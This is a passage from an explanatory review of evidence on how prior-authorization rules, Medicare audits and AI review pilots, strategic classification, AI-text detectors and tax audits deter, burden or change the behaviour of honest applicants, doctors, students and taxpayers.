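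This is strong evidence that prior authorization stops people from making eligible requests, but it depends on the assumption that plans approve eligible requests. If a plan wrongly refused some, or if doctors expected it to, the method would count the resulting loss as an effect of hassle.

Doctors with many patients in restricted plans cut prescribing to those patients more sharply, perhaps because the burden added up. Alpert and Sun found no sign that these doctors also prescribed less to patients in other plans.

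People reviewed these requests. Pharmacists decided the Pennsylvania ones, which arrived by phone or fax, and Part D plans also received most of their forms by fax. An AI system that approved qualifying patients within seconds might therefore prompt many requests that would otherwise not be made, even if the criteria stayed the same. But a system that required more documents could deter more requests.

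### Audits after the care

An audit after treatment can only take money back, so any fall in care comes entirely from what doctors and hospitals decide to do.

Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2023) studied Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractors, four private firms that each covered one region of the United States. From 2011 they could reclaim payments for hospital stays they judged unnecessary, and they kept 9% to 12.5% of the money. Medicare was mainly concerned about short stays, because it generally pays a fixed amount per stay regardless of length, and short stays paid about twice as well as longer ones relative to their cost.

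An algorithm flagged suspicious claims, and in 95% of audits a nurse or other reviewer then read the patient's records. Many AI gatekeepers work in a similar way today. In 2011, 57% of these manual reviews found nothing wrong.

Some of the firms audited far more than others. Shi compared neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of the regional borders, before and after the expansion in 2011. Raising the share of admissions audited by one percentage point, a 46% increase, led hospitals to admit 2% fewer patients. Of the resulting savings, 89% came from admissions that no longer took place and 11% from reclaimed payments. Officials had counted only the reclaimed payments when they assessed whether the programme was worth its cost.

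The 89% combines general and specific deterrence. At the programme's peak the firms audited 4% of all admissions, so many hospitals had already been audited and expected to be audited again. The 89% is also a share of money, so it doesn't measure how many of the missing patients needed to be admitted.

Admissions stayed lower even after the firms cut back their auditing. One likely reason is that hospitals had changed how they decide whom to admit. Those facing more audits were more likely to install software that compares a patient's records with insurers' rules while the doctor is still deciding, so that the hospital screens its own admissions. Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of that spending came in a single burst in 2011, which fits buying new systems better than constantly exchanging letters with auditors.

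Doctors can also escape an insurer's checks by avoiding its patients. According to Brot and colleagues' summary of *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away* (Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2021), doctors are less willing to contract with insurers that deny claims more aggressively. This affects every treatment a patient might need, including those that require no approval. If some patients can't find a doctor who takes their insurance, no doctor considers a procedure for them. A researcher who bases the expected number of procedures on patients who still see a doctor will leave them out.

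### Medicare's pilot with AI

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required approval in advance until 2026. On 1 January it began the WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) describes the six-year pilot, which applies to services that Medicare considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal, nerve stimulators, and epidural steroid injections for back pain. About 207,500 traditional Medicare patients in the six states received at least one of the selected services in 2024.

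In each state, a private technology company uses AI to help review the requests and earns a share of the savings from care it denies. Doctors whose requests are nearly always approved may become exempt from the requirement. That gives them a reason to hold back doubtful requests, as the German facility did when it screened its own applications.

Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) reported that doctors can provide the service without asking in advance and face a review afterwards. The pilot therefore combines prior authorization with something like the hospital audits that Shi studied. This complicates the split, because anyone who counted only requests would mistake a procedure done without one for a withdrawal.

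In a research letter in *JAMA* in October 2026, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured how Medicare's prior-authorization pilot affected use of the services it targeted. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of electronic health records, to compare the pilot states with the rest of the country from 2024 to June 2026. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), use of steroid injections in the pilot states was 15% lower than trends elsewhere would predict, and use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower. The gap was wider in the first three months than in the next three.

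Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, sets out the raw changes. The last column here compares them.

| Services | Pilot states | Other states | Pilot states relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −18% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | −19% |
| Planned for the pilot but not included | −2% | +5% | −7% |

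Medicare had planned to include some other services in the pilot but left them out. If something other than prior authorization had reduced treatment in the pilot states, such as a shortage of specialists, use of these services should have fallen too. It barely changed, and the difference between the states was not statistically significant. Levin-Scherz takes this as a sign that prior authorization caused the drop in use of the targeted services.

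That is probably right, but the check covers so few procedures that a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. KFF names two postponed services, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure, which together made up less than 1% of spending on the services first selected. If the 7% gap reflected a wider trend in the pilot states, removing it would shrink the raw gaps for the targeted services to about 13%, which is still large. For steroid injections, most of the gap comes from a rise in other states, so the estimate also depends on assuming that injections would otherwise have risen as much in the pilot states.

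The records include patients who are not on Medicare, so the figures may understate the change among patients the pilot covers. For example, if traditional Medicare patients normally receive half of the steroid injections in the database and nobody else's treatment changed, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among them. But doctors may have changed their habits for all patients, whoever pays. Alpert and Sun found no such spillover in Pennsylvania, though they studied a different kind of treatment.

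Health records show which procedures took place but not which were requested, so the study can't separate requests that were never made from those that were refused or delayed. Barnett suggests that doctors "may be adapting rapidly", which could mean that they have stopped asking, found substitutes or learned to write better requests. Delay probably played some part. Hospitals and doctors reported confusion about the new rules in the first weeks, according to KFF, and providers complained that the AI systems mishandled requests. A steady delay would reduce the first quarter's count but leave the second quarter's close to normal. The gap narrowed in the second quarter but didn't close, so a steady delay can't be the whole explanation.

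The study also can't isolate the effect of AI. Its comparison states had no general requirement for approval of these services in traditional Medicare, so the results show what happened when Medicare introduced prior authorization and AI review together. To learn what AI adds, Medicare would have to apply the same rules with human reviewers in some states and AI in others. With people reading the forms, prior authorization produced falls of about 27% in Part D and 15% in Pennsylvania, so it could explain a fall of 15% to 20% without AI.

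The records also don't show who needed the missing treatment. Neprash says the key open question is "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Levin-Scherz, a physician, describes the targeted services as low-value care but accepts that some patients might benefit from them.

### Whether patients come to harm

A systematic review, *Adverse effects of health plan prior authorization on clinical effectiveness* (2025), covered 25 studies in fields including cancer care, cardiology and mental health. It found that prior authorization was associated with worsening disease, preventable hospitalizations, longer hospital stays and lower rates of disease-free survival. Shi looked for harm from hospital audits and found none.

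Shi's test used a 2013 Medicare rule that stopped auditors from questioning the need for a stay that lasted past two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival at the emergency department. A patient who arrives at 11 p.m. passes the second midnight after 25 hours, but one who arrives at 1 a.m. passes it after 47. Admitting patients who arrived just after midnight therefore carried a higher risk of audit. Those patients tended to be somewhat sicker than those who arrived just before midnight, both before and after 2013, so Shi examined how the difference between the two groups changed when the rule began.

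Hospitals in Florida, where the data include the hour of arrival, began admitting fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight. The chance of admission fell by up to 25% for those of medium severity. But patients who arrived after midnight were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even in this middle group. Admissions fell mainly at hospitals that already had software for checking medical necessity.

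The two findings may both be correct, because they concern different kinds of care. In Shi's test, emergency staff had already seen the patients, and hospitals could still treat them without admitting them. The hospitals also chose whom to send home, and those with software had help judging who needed a bed. A cancer patient waiting for an insurer to approve a drug may get nothing in the meantime. If the doctor's office is short of time, the paperwork can keep a patient from getting a drug they badly need.

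Differences in method also matter. The review set out to collect evidence of harmful effects, so it would not give equal attention to patients whom prior authorization spared a useless or dangerous treatment. The review says that a small number of retrospective studies can't adequately quantify the harm. Such studies compare past patients who faced delays with those who didn't, and the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, an insurer may take longer over a complicated case, and a patient with a complicated illness is more likely to do badly anyway.

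Shi's comparison largely avoids that problem, but it could miss some harms. The data don't record deaths outside the hospital visits they cover, and 30 days is too short to see a slow disease get worse. Harm to a few people can also barely change an average. For example, 200 of every 1,000 after-midnight patients might normally return within a month. If hospitals turn away 50 whom they would once have admitted, and 5 of those return only because they were turned away, the return rate rises from 20% to 20.5%, which a study could easily fail to detect.

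The Part D study combined random assignment with prior authorization for drugs, but its estimates were too imprecise to settle the matter. In the 2023 version, patients whose plans restricted the most of their existing drugs had a death rate 2.6% higher than others, but the data were compatible with anything from a 3.1% fall to an 8.2% rise. For the new blood thinners, the effect on strokes could have been anywhere from a 7% fall to an 11% rise.

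The review proposes that health plans report national quality measures, with claims data used to track what happens to patients after delays and denials. This would give much better evidence about refusals, but none about patients whose doctors never sent a request.

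## Requests that are reworded or documented differently

Doctors who do ask for approval consider the insurer's rule when choosing what to put in the request. Job applicants and students make similar choices when they expect software to screen their work. Some of their changes make the truth easier for the gatekeeper to detect, others hide it, and nearly all take time.

### How a higher bar costs qualified people

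Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats it as a game between the designer of a classifier and the people it sorts. The designer first publishes the classifier. Each person can then change their features in response, but does so only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or money the change takes. The designer foresees this and looks for the classifier that will best sort people by their original features.

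The paper opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so an admissions office might want to count them. Parents who hear about this can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read. Hardt and colleagues call this *gaming* and describe it as "not dishonest or against the rules". Keeping the rule secret does not reliably prevent it, because people can work out much of the rule from who gets in.

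A designer who expects gaming can raise the bar. Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the good risks are those who would score above 60 without any padding. Each applicant would spend up to 20 hours to get a loan, and each extra point takes an hour of opening and shuffling accounts. If the bar is 60, everyone who starts between 40 and 60 will pad their score to reach it, so the lender accepts many bad risks. If the lender moves the bar to 80, people who start below 60 would need more than 20 hours, so they give up. Everyone who starts above 60 needs less than 20 hours and will still reach the bar, so the lender's decisions are all correct again.

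However, an applicant who starts at 65 must now spend 15 to prove what was already true. If she doesn't know that other people pad their scores, or dislikes doing it herself, the lender turns her down, because a truthful file looks weak to a gatekeeper that allows for padding.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the *social burden* as the average effort qualified people need to get accepted. If the good risks in the example start evenly spaced between 60 and 100, half of them start below the new bar and need 10 points on average to reach it, so the burden is 5 points per good risk. Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever a better score takes more work. A designer who makes a classifier more accurate than the one that ignores gaming must also increase the burden on qualified people.

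The designer can raise the bar only partway. With the bar at 70, only bad risks who start above 50 get through, which halves the number of mistakes if the bad risks are also evenly spaced. The burden is 1.25, a quarter of what it is with the bar at 80. Milli and colleagues suggest this kind of compromise for aid organisations after a disaster. People who need help may find it very hard to change the information the classifier uses, but exaggerated claims would use up scarce supplies.

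The burden also falls unevenly. If each point costs some applicants 2 instead of 1, a creditworthy applicant who starts at 65 would have to spend 30 to gain 20, and so would withdraw. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Creditworthy Black borrowers therefore tend to need a larger increase to qualify, and the gap in burden widens as the required score rises. The scores are real, but the researchers had to assume what each point costs, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

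Many gatekeepers review in stages, with software first and a person afterwards. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can make gaming easier and let more unqualified people pass, because an applicant who has passed one test can rework the file for the next without worrying about the first. In one example, satisfying two tests at once takes 1.41 units of effort, while satisfying them in turn takes 1.25.

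### Three changes that can look the same

Applicants can sometimes change whether they qualify by changing their features, a possibility these models exclude. A borrower who pays off a debt becomes a better risk, which is *real improvement*. One who adds a missing payslip supplies *better evidence* of something already true. One who invents an employer commits *misrepresentation*. All three changes may raise the lender's score by the same amount.

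Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, count a change as improvement if it raises the true outcome, such as the ability to repay, and as gaming if it alters only the classifier's prediction. By that definition, the payslip and the invented employer are both gaming. The definition suits a designer who wants to know whether a rule makes people better borrowers. This account adds a second distinction, between true and false files, because it is needed to judge whether the borrower is honest. The unread books are a borderline case, because the count is accurate but the parents want the school to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

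Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that screens programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. Candidates who contribute more become better at the job if contributing teaches people to program, but the extra work shows little about their ability if good programmers just tend to contribute. One could add a candidate who lists old contributions she had forgotten to mention, and another who submits dozens of trivial corrections to raise his count. The company's classifier registers a higher number for all of these candidates.

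The paper proves that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is as hard as working out what causes what. Past data may show that contributors are better programmers without showing why. Using only features that cause the outcome isn't enough either. A classifier can encourage improvement through a feature that has no effect on skill, if the easiest way to raise that feature is to become more skilled.

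In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can reward the right kind of effort. In their classroom example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. A student can raise both scores by studying, only the test score by cheating on the test, or only the homework score by copying answers.

Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, and an hour on either shortcut adds 3 points to one of them. If the two scores count equally, study adds 2 points to the final grade and a shortcut adds 1.5, so the student studies. If the test counts for 80% of the grade, an hour of cheating on it adds 2.4 points, which is more than study adds. The teacher can therefore encourage study by choosing the weights well. But if each shortcut added 5 points, a student who spent half an hour on each would gain 2.5 points on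 both scores, which is better than an hour of study under any weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in such a case no rule that rewards higher scores can get the student to study. They also prove that whenever some such rule can, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

People can end up worse off when they change what a system records about them, even if the record stays accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about a tool that scores families for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool counts past use of public services, including food stamps, so a family might avoid help it needs in order to keep its score low.

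### What doctors put in the file

If an insurer approves a drug only for patients with a certain symptom, doctors have a reason to record that symptom. In *Revealed Opportunism* (2016), Kahan, Waitman and Chinitz looked for signs of this at Leumit Health Services, an Israeli managed care organisation.

ACE inhibitors, a common treatment for high blood pressure, give some patients a persistent cough. Angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs) treat the same condition, but at the time they cost much more. Leumit required approval for ARBs, and a patient could qualify by having had side effects from an ACE inhibitor. As cheap generics arrived, Leumit dropped the requirement for the ARB losartan in 2009 and for the last two ARBs in 2011. If doctors had been inventing side effects to get approval, they should have recorded fewer once they no longer needed it.

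The study covered 151,845 patients on ACE inhibitors, and recorded side effects did fall. Among patients new to the drugs, the rate fell from 10 per 1,000 in 2007 to 4.6 in 2012. Among those who had taken them for at least a year, it fell from 5.4 per 1,000 in 2008 to 1.9 in 2012. The second fall looks more suspicious because the cough usually starts within months and rarely first appears after a year.

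Honest doctors could have produced the same pattern by coding a cough when the insurer required proof of it, then changing prescriptions without coding the cough once the insurer stopped asking. Published studies found coughing or narrowed airways in 1% to 39% of patients on these drugs, while Leumit's doctors recorded side effects in about 1% of new patients even in the peak year, so they probably left most real cases out of the coded records throughout. The requirement may therefore have led them to document more real coughs, which would make the extra records better evidence rather than misrepresentation.

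Kahan, Waitman and Chinitz think gaming is the likelier explanation, partly because of what doctors wrote on the request forms. Many gave the failure of an ACE inhibitor as their reason for wanting an ARB, although research had not found ARBs more effective. The researchers suspect that some of these doctors invented a cough to get what they believed was a better drug. But no laboratory test or scan can confirm a cough, so the records can't show how many doctors invented one. The study also had no comparison group, and the decline among new patients began in 2008, before Leumit dropped any of the requirements. The researchers guess that losartan's manufacturer had stopped promoting it to doctors by then.

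A commentary published with the study argues that doctors who deceive insurers give those insurers grounds to keep demanding proof. Doctors who write truthful files have to meet the same demands. The bar rises in the same way in strategic classification. The commentary also cites Freeman and colleagues' observation that many doctors have no qualms about deceiving an insurer that has refused to authorise a patient's care.

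Researchers can survey doctors about whether they have changed a diagnosis, although some will not admit it. In the survey of American prescribers that included this question, those who felt a heavier burden from prior authorization reported changing diagnoses more often. The link was weak, with reported changes rising by 0.13 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in felt burden. The question did not distinguish honest changes from false ones.

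Medicare's WISeR pilot is a recent example of the burden that providing better evidence can create. RISE Health's *New report* describes interviews that WP Intelligence, a Washington Post service, held with providers in the pilot. They reported many initial denials, requests for more documents, and more return visits by elderly patients "solely to bolster documentation". If a patient already met the rule, such a visit is a clear case of social burden, because the patient makes another trip and the doctor gives up an appointment only to add to the file. The report doesn't give the number of visits, and providers who dislike the pilot may have been keener to talk about it. Some of the visits may also have shown that a patient did not qualify.

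### How people describe themselves to an AI

Models of strategic classification usually assume that people know the classifier's rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) points out that they often don't, because the classifier is too complex or its owner keeps it private. They have to guess what the gatekeeper will accept, and they guess differently when it is an AI.

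*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Some participants expected an AI to assess them and others expected a human, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of AI, which the data on Medicare's pilot cannot do. Participants tended to believe that an AI values analytical thinking over feeling and intuition, and they described themselves accordingly.

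In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how they would approach an unspecified task. On a seven-point scale, those who expected an AI rated themselves higher on analytical thinking than those who expected a human (6.00 versus 5.59) and lower on intuition (4.20 versus 4.82). The difference in analytical thinking was moderate, at 0.44 standard deviations. In a sample of 1,166 people chosen to match the American population by age, gender and ethnicity, the difference was 0.30 standard deviations and was larger among younger people.

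Those participants had nothing to gain from their answers. In another experiment, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they could join a research pool. Four of the attributes were analytical, and their ranks could add up to between 10 (all four first) and 26 (all four last). The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person. This difference is small, equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

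Goergen and colleagues found a similar result in a field test. They advertised a real event-planning job twice on the freelancing site Upwork, once with AI assessment and once with human assessment. Among 278 applicants, those facing AI rated themselves as more analytical, averaging 4.41 on a scale from intuitive to analytical, against 4.02 for the others. They could not fully randomise who saw which advertisement, so this result is weaker evidence than the experiments.

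One experiment also included a group who described themselves without being assessed. They averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 under human assessment and 5.85 under AI assessment. Both kinds of assessment therefore raised the average, but AI assessment raised it more than twice as much. For a job that required a score above 6, Goergen and colleagues calculate that 27% of participants would qualify only if an AI assessed them. Some of those people might have scored above 6 without AI assessment, since answers vary from day to day, and the researchers chose the cut-off themselves.

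The effect depended on what people believed about AI. Participants who first had to write down why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected ranked the attributes much as people facing a human did. Those who had to explain why it might be able to focus on emotions presented themselves as even less analytical than people facing a human did. In another experiment, some participants were told that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision. Their median total was 19, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone. Having a human make the final decision, as many gatekeepers do, therefore reduced the effect but did not remove it.

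These studies measure how people described themselves, mostly in online panels, not how well they would do the job. They also don't show whether people are exaggerating or only changing what they emphasise. An applicant who mentions her careful planning to an AI and her warmth to a human may be telling the truth both times. If the AI doesn't favour analytical people, applicants may, by presenting themselves as analytical, hide the qualities that would have got them hired.

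Applicants now also use AI to write their applications. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) model an employer who can see credentials and work history but must judge other qualities from materials such as cover letters. Applicants can write letters that make them look better than they are, and some can do this more easily than others.

AI harms selection more through differences in applicants' skill with it than by improving everyone's letters. Suppose two applicants have the same credentials, and their honest letters would score 60 and 50. If AI adds 20 points to both, the employer sees 80 and 70 and still picks the better applicant. If the weaker applicant uses AI skilfully and gains 30 points while the stronger gains none, the employer sees 80 for the weaker applicant and 60 for the stronger, and picks the weaker one.

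Qian and Yu prove that as these differences grow, the rule that best balances the quality of hires against applicants' effort comes to rely on credentials alone. They call this *strategic feature collapse*. It hurts honest applicants with thin credentials, who needed the letter to show what the credentials missed. Letters can still help a little if the employer hires people with strong credentials directly and lets some of the others compete by letter. But an employer who ignores applicants' effort may keep requiring letters from everyone. In one of the paper's examples, letters don't change who gets hired, yet applicants put almost as much effort into them as the job is worth.

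The theory assumes that, among people with the same credentials, skill at polishing a letter is unrelated to skill at the job. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers and applicants most, which would break that assumption. They also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which writing assistance led to more hiring because it made résumés clearer. The tool may have given employers better evidence of those applicants' ability rather than disguising it.

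### Honest students and AI detectors

Schools and universities use AI-text detectors to estimate whether a machine wrote a student's work. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) explains that these tools typically measure how predictable the words are and how much the sentences vary. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and plainer sentences, so their writing can look machine-generated. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from a British higher education think tank, cites a Stanford study in which seven detectors misclassified over 61% of essays by non-native English writers.

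Detectors differ so much that a student can't easily learn how to avoid being flagged. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared each of 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers with a version corrected by a professional English editor. Across 13 detectors, the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%. The same edits raised the AI score on some detectors and lowered it on others. A student who rewrites an essay to lower its score on one detector may therefore raise its score on the one that the university uses.

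Using AI within the rules can also look like cheating. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on academic abstracts. The detectors frequently flagged abstracts that an AI had only refined, which some university policies allow. They could often tell AI-modified abstracts from the originals, and given one of each from 2023 to 2025, the detector Pangram would score the AI-modified one higher about 91% of the time. But when the researchers ran AI-labelled text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to escape detection, the detectors caught less than 4% of it.

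So a student who asks an AI to tidy her grammar may get into trouble, while one who submits a disguised machine-written essay does not. As in the classroom example, the shortcut takes little work and honest effort can lower the score. The test used only one AI model and one humanizer, and the researchers did not verify that the refined abstracts contained only grammatical edits.

Honest students therefore have good reason to change how they work. The evidence that they do comes mainly from their own accounts, and much of it is anecdotal. Jacobs, in *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, describes a student who reworded an essay on a Kurt Vonnegut story after a checker on a school laptop flagged it over the word "devoid". Jacobs also reports that some strong writers tone down their style. Rewording an essay to satisfy a checker doesn't change who wrote it and may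 make it worse.

Other students collect proof that they wrote their own work. Muhlbauer, in *Reflective Practice*, found students at the City University of New York advising one another online to keep a record of how they wrote each piece, share their AI-detector scores and be ready to discuss the work in person. When an instructor there thought a paper too polished, the student admitted revising it with the writing tool Grammarly but denied generating it with AI, and offered to produce the version history. Such a record gives better evidence of how a paper was written without changing the facts, but even students who are never accused have to keep one if they want the protection.

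A false accusation can push a student towards AI. Techdirt (2026) recounts an instructor's story about a student who had never planned to use AI tools but, after being falsely accused, bought several subscriptions and studied how detectors work. The student decided not to tell other professors about the experience for fear of making a bad impression.

For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong surveyed 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025. The risk of being accused of cheating was the most common reason students gave for being less likely to use AI, cited by 42% according to The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026). Fewer students gave this reason than a year earlier. The question did not distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones, so some of the 42% may have held back from actual cheating.

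The worry has not kept many students away from AI altogether. In the same survey, 95% used it in some way. The share who had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work rose from 8% to 12% in a year, while the share using AI to generate text for any purpose fell from 64% to 56%. Stephenson and Armstrong don't know why fewer students generated text. If fear of detectors were the main cause, one would expect fewer students to put AI-generated text into assessed work too, since that is the riskiest use.

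A YouGov poll found that 75% of British students who used AI felt some stress about a detector wrongly flagging their work. FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’* (2026) reports 81% for international students and 74% for domestic ones, a smaller gap than the Stanford error rates might suggest. These figures measure stress, not changes in how students write, and Studiosity, a company that sells support services to students, commissioned the poll.

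Some autistic writers report a similar problem. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a student who, after a false accusation, thought her "formulaic" style might resemble AI, and a professor accused of using AI to write emails. For *Do AI Detectors Work?*, Davalos and Yin interviewed an autistic student whose work a detector had flagged and who feared losing her place at university. These cases show how serious a false accusation can be, and so why a student might put hours into avoiding one, but they don't show how often detectors misjudge autistic writers.

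The evidence from student writing is less clear. The University of Warwick describes an analysis of 4,820 student reports, totalling 17 million words, written over ten years. The language has become more sophisticated and formal since 2022, so students as a whole have not been simplifying their prose. But the study did not identify who used AI. If a minority wrote more plainly to avoid detectors while many others polished their work with AI, average sophistication and formality would still rise.

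In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, an instructor reports that the share of student prose flagged as AI fell from 42% in autumn 2025 to 6% in spring 2026. That spring the instructor ran the Pangram detector on every reading response, told students about it, gave zeros for AI-written work and required links to version histories. More students also dropped the course early. The figures come from one instructor's classes and don't separate the effects of the detector, the penalties and the version histories. The instructor doesn't know whether students stopped using AI or got better at hiding it, and the fall in flags can't show whether any of them also gave up help that the rules allowed.

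## What people do after a tax audit or a benefit check

Taxpayers file again the year after an audit, so researchers can see whether it changed what they report. One worry is that people who reported everything, and then had to prove it to a suspicious official, may report less next time. A well-known American study seems to show this, but two large studies of random audits found that people whose returns passed kept reporting much as before. There is better evidence that checks lead some people to stop claiming benefits, although it is often unclear whether those people were entitled to them.

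None of these studies tested AI. In the ordinary American audits described here, a computer scored returns for risk and people examined them, which is close to how the IRS now uses AI.

### Why an audit might change nothing

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo set out the standard economic model of tax evasion in 1972. The taxpayer in their model knows her income, the tax rate, the chance of an audit and the penalty, and hides whatever amount of income she expects to benefit her most. Beer, Erard and colleagues point out in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (2025) that an audit gives this taxpayer no new information, and so no reason to change her next return. Kasper and Rablen note one exception in *Tax compliance after an audit* (2023). A fine leaves her poorer, and the model assumes that poorer people take fewer risks, so it predicts that she will hide less afterwards. It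 predicts no change in someone who passes an audit, because she pays no fine.

Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, use a version in which hiding more income makes detection more likely. If the taxpayer hides an amount *e*, her expected gain is

*te* × [1 − (1 + *θ*)*p*(*e*)],

where *t* is the tax rate, *p*(*e*) is the chance of detection and *θ* is the penalty as a multiple of the evaded tax. Suppose the penalty equals the evaded tax (*θ* = 1) and the chance of detection is *e*/10,000, so that hiding £1,000 carries a 10% risk. She then gains most by hiding £2,500.

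An audit can change this amount if she was unsure how likely she was to be caught. If it convinces her that the authority is twice as likely to find any given sum as she had thought, she will hide £1,250. If the auditor misses something obvious and she halves her estimate, she will hide £5,000. She may also think that the authority won't audit her again soon. Researchers call this the *bomb-crater effect*, after soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in craters because they thought a second bomb was unlikely to land in the same place.

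The odds of being caught don't matter to someone who would never cheat, but an audit could still change her tax returns in two ways. She may lose trust in the tax authority and become less willing to pay in full, or she may learn that she has been getting the rules wrong. Learning the rules makes her returns more accurate, whether her tax goes up or down.

### Lower reports after an audit that finds nothing

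*Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019) compared 2,453 self-employed Americans whose 2007 tax returns the IRS had audited with similar people it had not audited. Those whom the auditors assessed for more tax reported 64% more taxable income on their next return than they would have without the audit, while those who owed nothing more reported about 15% less. After three years, the first group reported 44% more and the second 21% less than they would have without the audit.

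The 15% figure is imprecise, since the data were compatible with a fall of about 1% to 30%. The fall is consistent with honest taxpayers resenting being audited, and Beer and colleagues list lost trust among the possible explanations. But they could not tell which explanation was right, and several of the others don't involve honest people becoming dishonest.

Auditors don't find everything, so some of the people they found owed nothing more had probably hidden income. These people may have hidden more the next year because they had got away with it.

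Others may have been paying too much. The study put everyone who didn't owe more tax into one group, including people whose tax the auditor reduced. A cautious plumber who learns from an audit that she can deduct the cost of her van will report less income from then on. She had been over-complying, as Calfee and Craswell's model predicts some people will when the rules are unclear. Her returns are now more accurate, but the study would count the change as a fall in compliance.

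Neither explanation easily accounts for the first year, because most of the audits were still open when the next return was due, so many taxpayers didn't yet know the result. Taxpayers could begin to lose trust as soon as the IRS asks questions.

Another problem is that taxpayers did not pass or fail at random. An IRS formula and an experienced examiner chose which returns to audit, and the contents of each return largely determined the outcome. Beer and colleagues matched each group with unaudited people who had similar risk scores, incomes and business profits. They could not match people on the accuracy of their returns, because nobody had checked the unaudited returns.

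This can mislead. Suppose that everyone earns 100, that each year a random half of taxpayers mistakenly report only 80, and that audits change nobody's behaviour.

| | Average report, audited year | Average report, next year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited, mistake found | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Audited, no mistake | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Not audited | 90 | 90 | 0 |

People who passed the audit made no mistakes that year, and half of them made one the next, so they only seem to have become less honest compared with the unaudited group. People who failed seem to have become more honest. Matching people on reported income would solve the problem here, because everyone earns the same. It may not with real incomes, since someone who reports 100 may have earned 100, or may have earned 125 and left out a fifth.

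### People who pass random audits

Britain's tax authority audits some returns at random. In *Behavioral Responses to Taxpayer Audits*, Gemmell and Ratto (2012) found that people who passed an audit complied less afterwards, while people who failed complied more. They compared both groups with the same unaudited taxpayers. Random selection makes the audited people as a whole resemble the unaudited ones, but it doesn't ensure that those who passed do. According to a summary of a talk by Gemmell, some taxpayers' responses were especially clear once they had the auditor's verdict.

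Advani and colleagues later used fuller data from the same programme. The authority had selected more than 53,000 returns over 11 years and audited about two thirds of them. To avoid the problem in the table, the researchers compared people who had passed an audit with people who would pass one in a later year. They also measured changes from the year before the audited return. In the invented example, the people who pass have an average of 90 both in that year and after the audit, so the false effect disappears.

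People who passed an audit did not change what they reported. Four years later, people with errors were still 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to report higher tax than before the audit. Advani and colleagues kept this conclusion in the version they published in 2023. Their test recorded whether someone's tax was higher than before the audit, but not by how much. It could miss a person whose tax was already falling and who then began to hide a little income.

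Random audits in Norway are especially relevant to honest people because they checked deductions, which a nervous taxpayer might give up even when they are valid. Most Norwegians receive a return that the tax authority has already filled in, but they can add "other deductions", such as the cost of a home office. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties* (Hebous, Jia and colleagues, 2020) studied people who claimed between 5,000 and 50,000 kroner in these deductions. The authority audited about a tenth of them at random, found mistakes in about 36% of the claims it checked, and penalised fewer than 1% of those it audited.

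People whose claims the tax authority corrected deducted 12% less the next year and 5% less in the fifth year. People it cleared showed no clear change. Their claims fell by an estimated 400 kroner in the first year, compared with average claims of about 22,000 in the audited year, but a difference that small could easily be chance. As a group, they didn't start claiming much more or give up many valid deductions.

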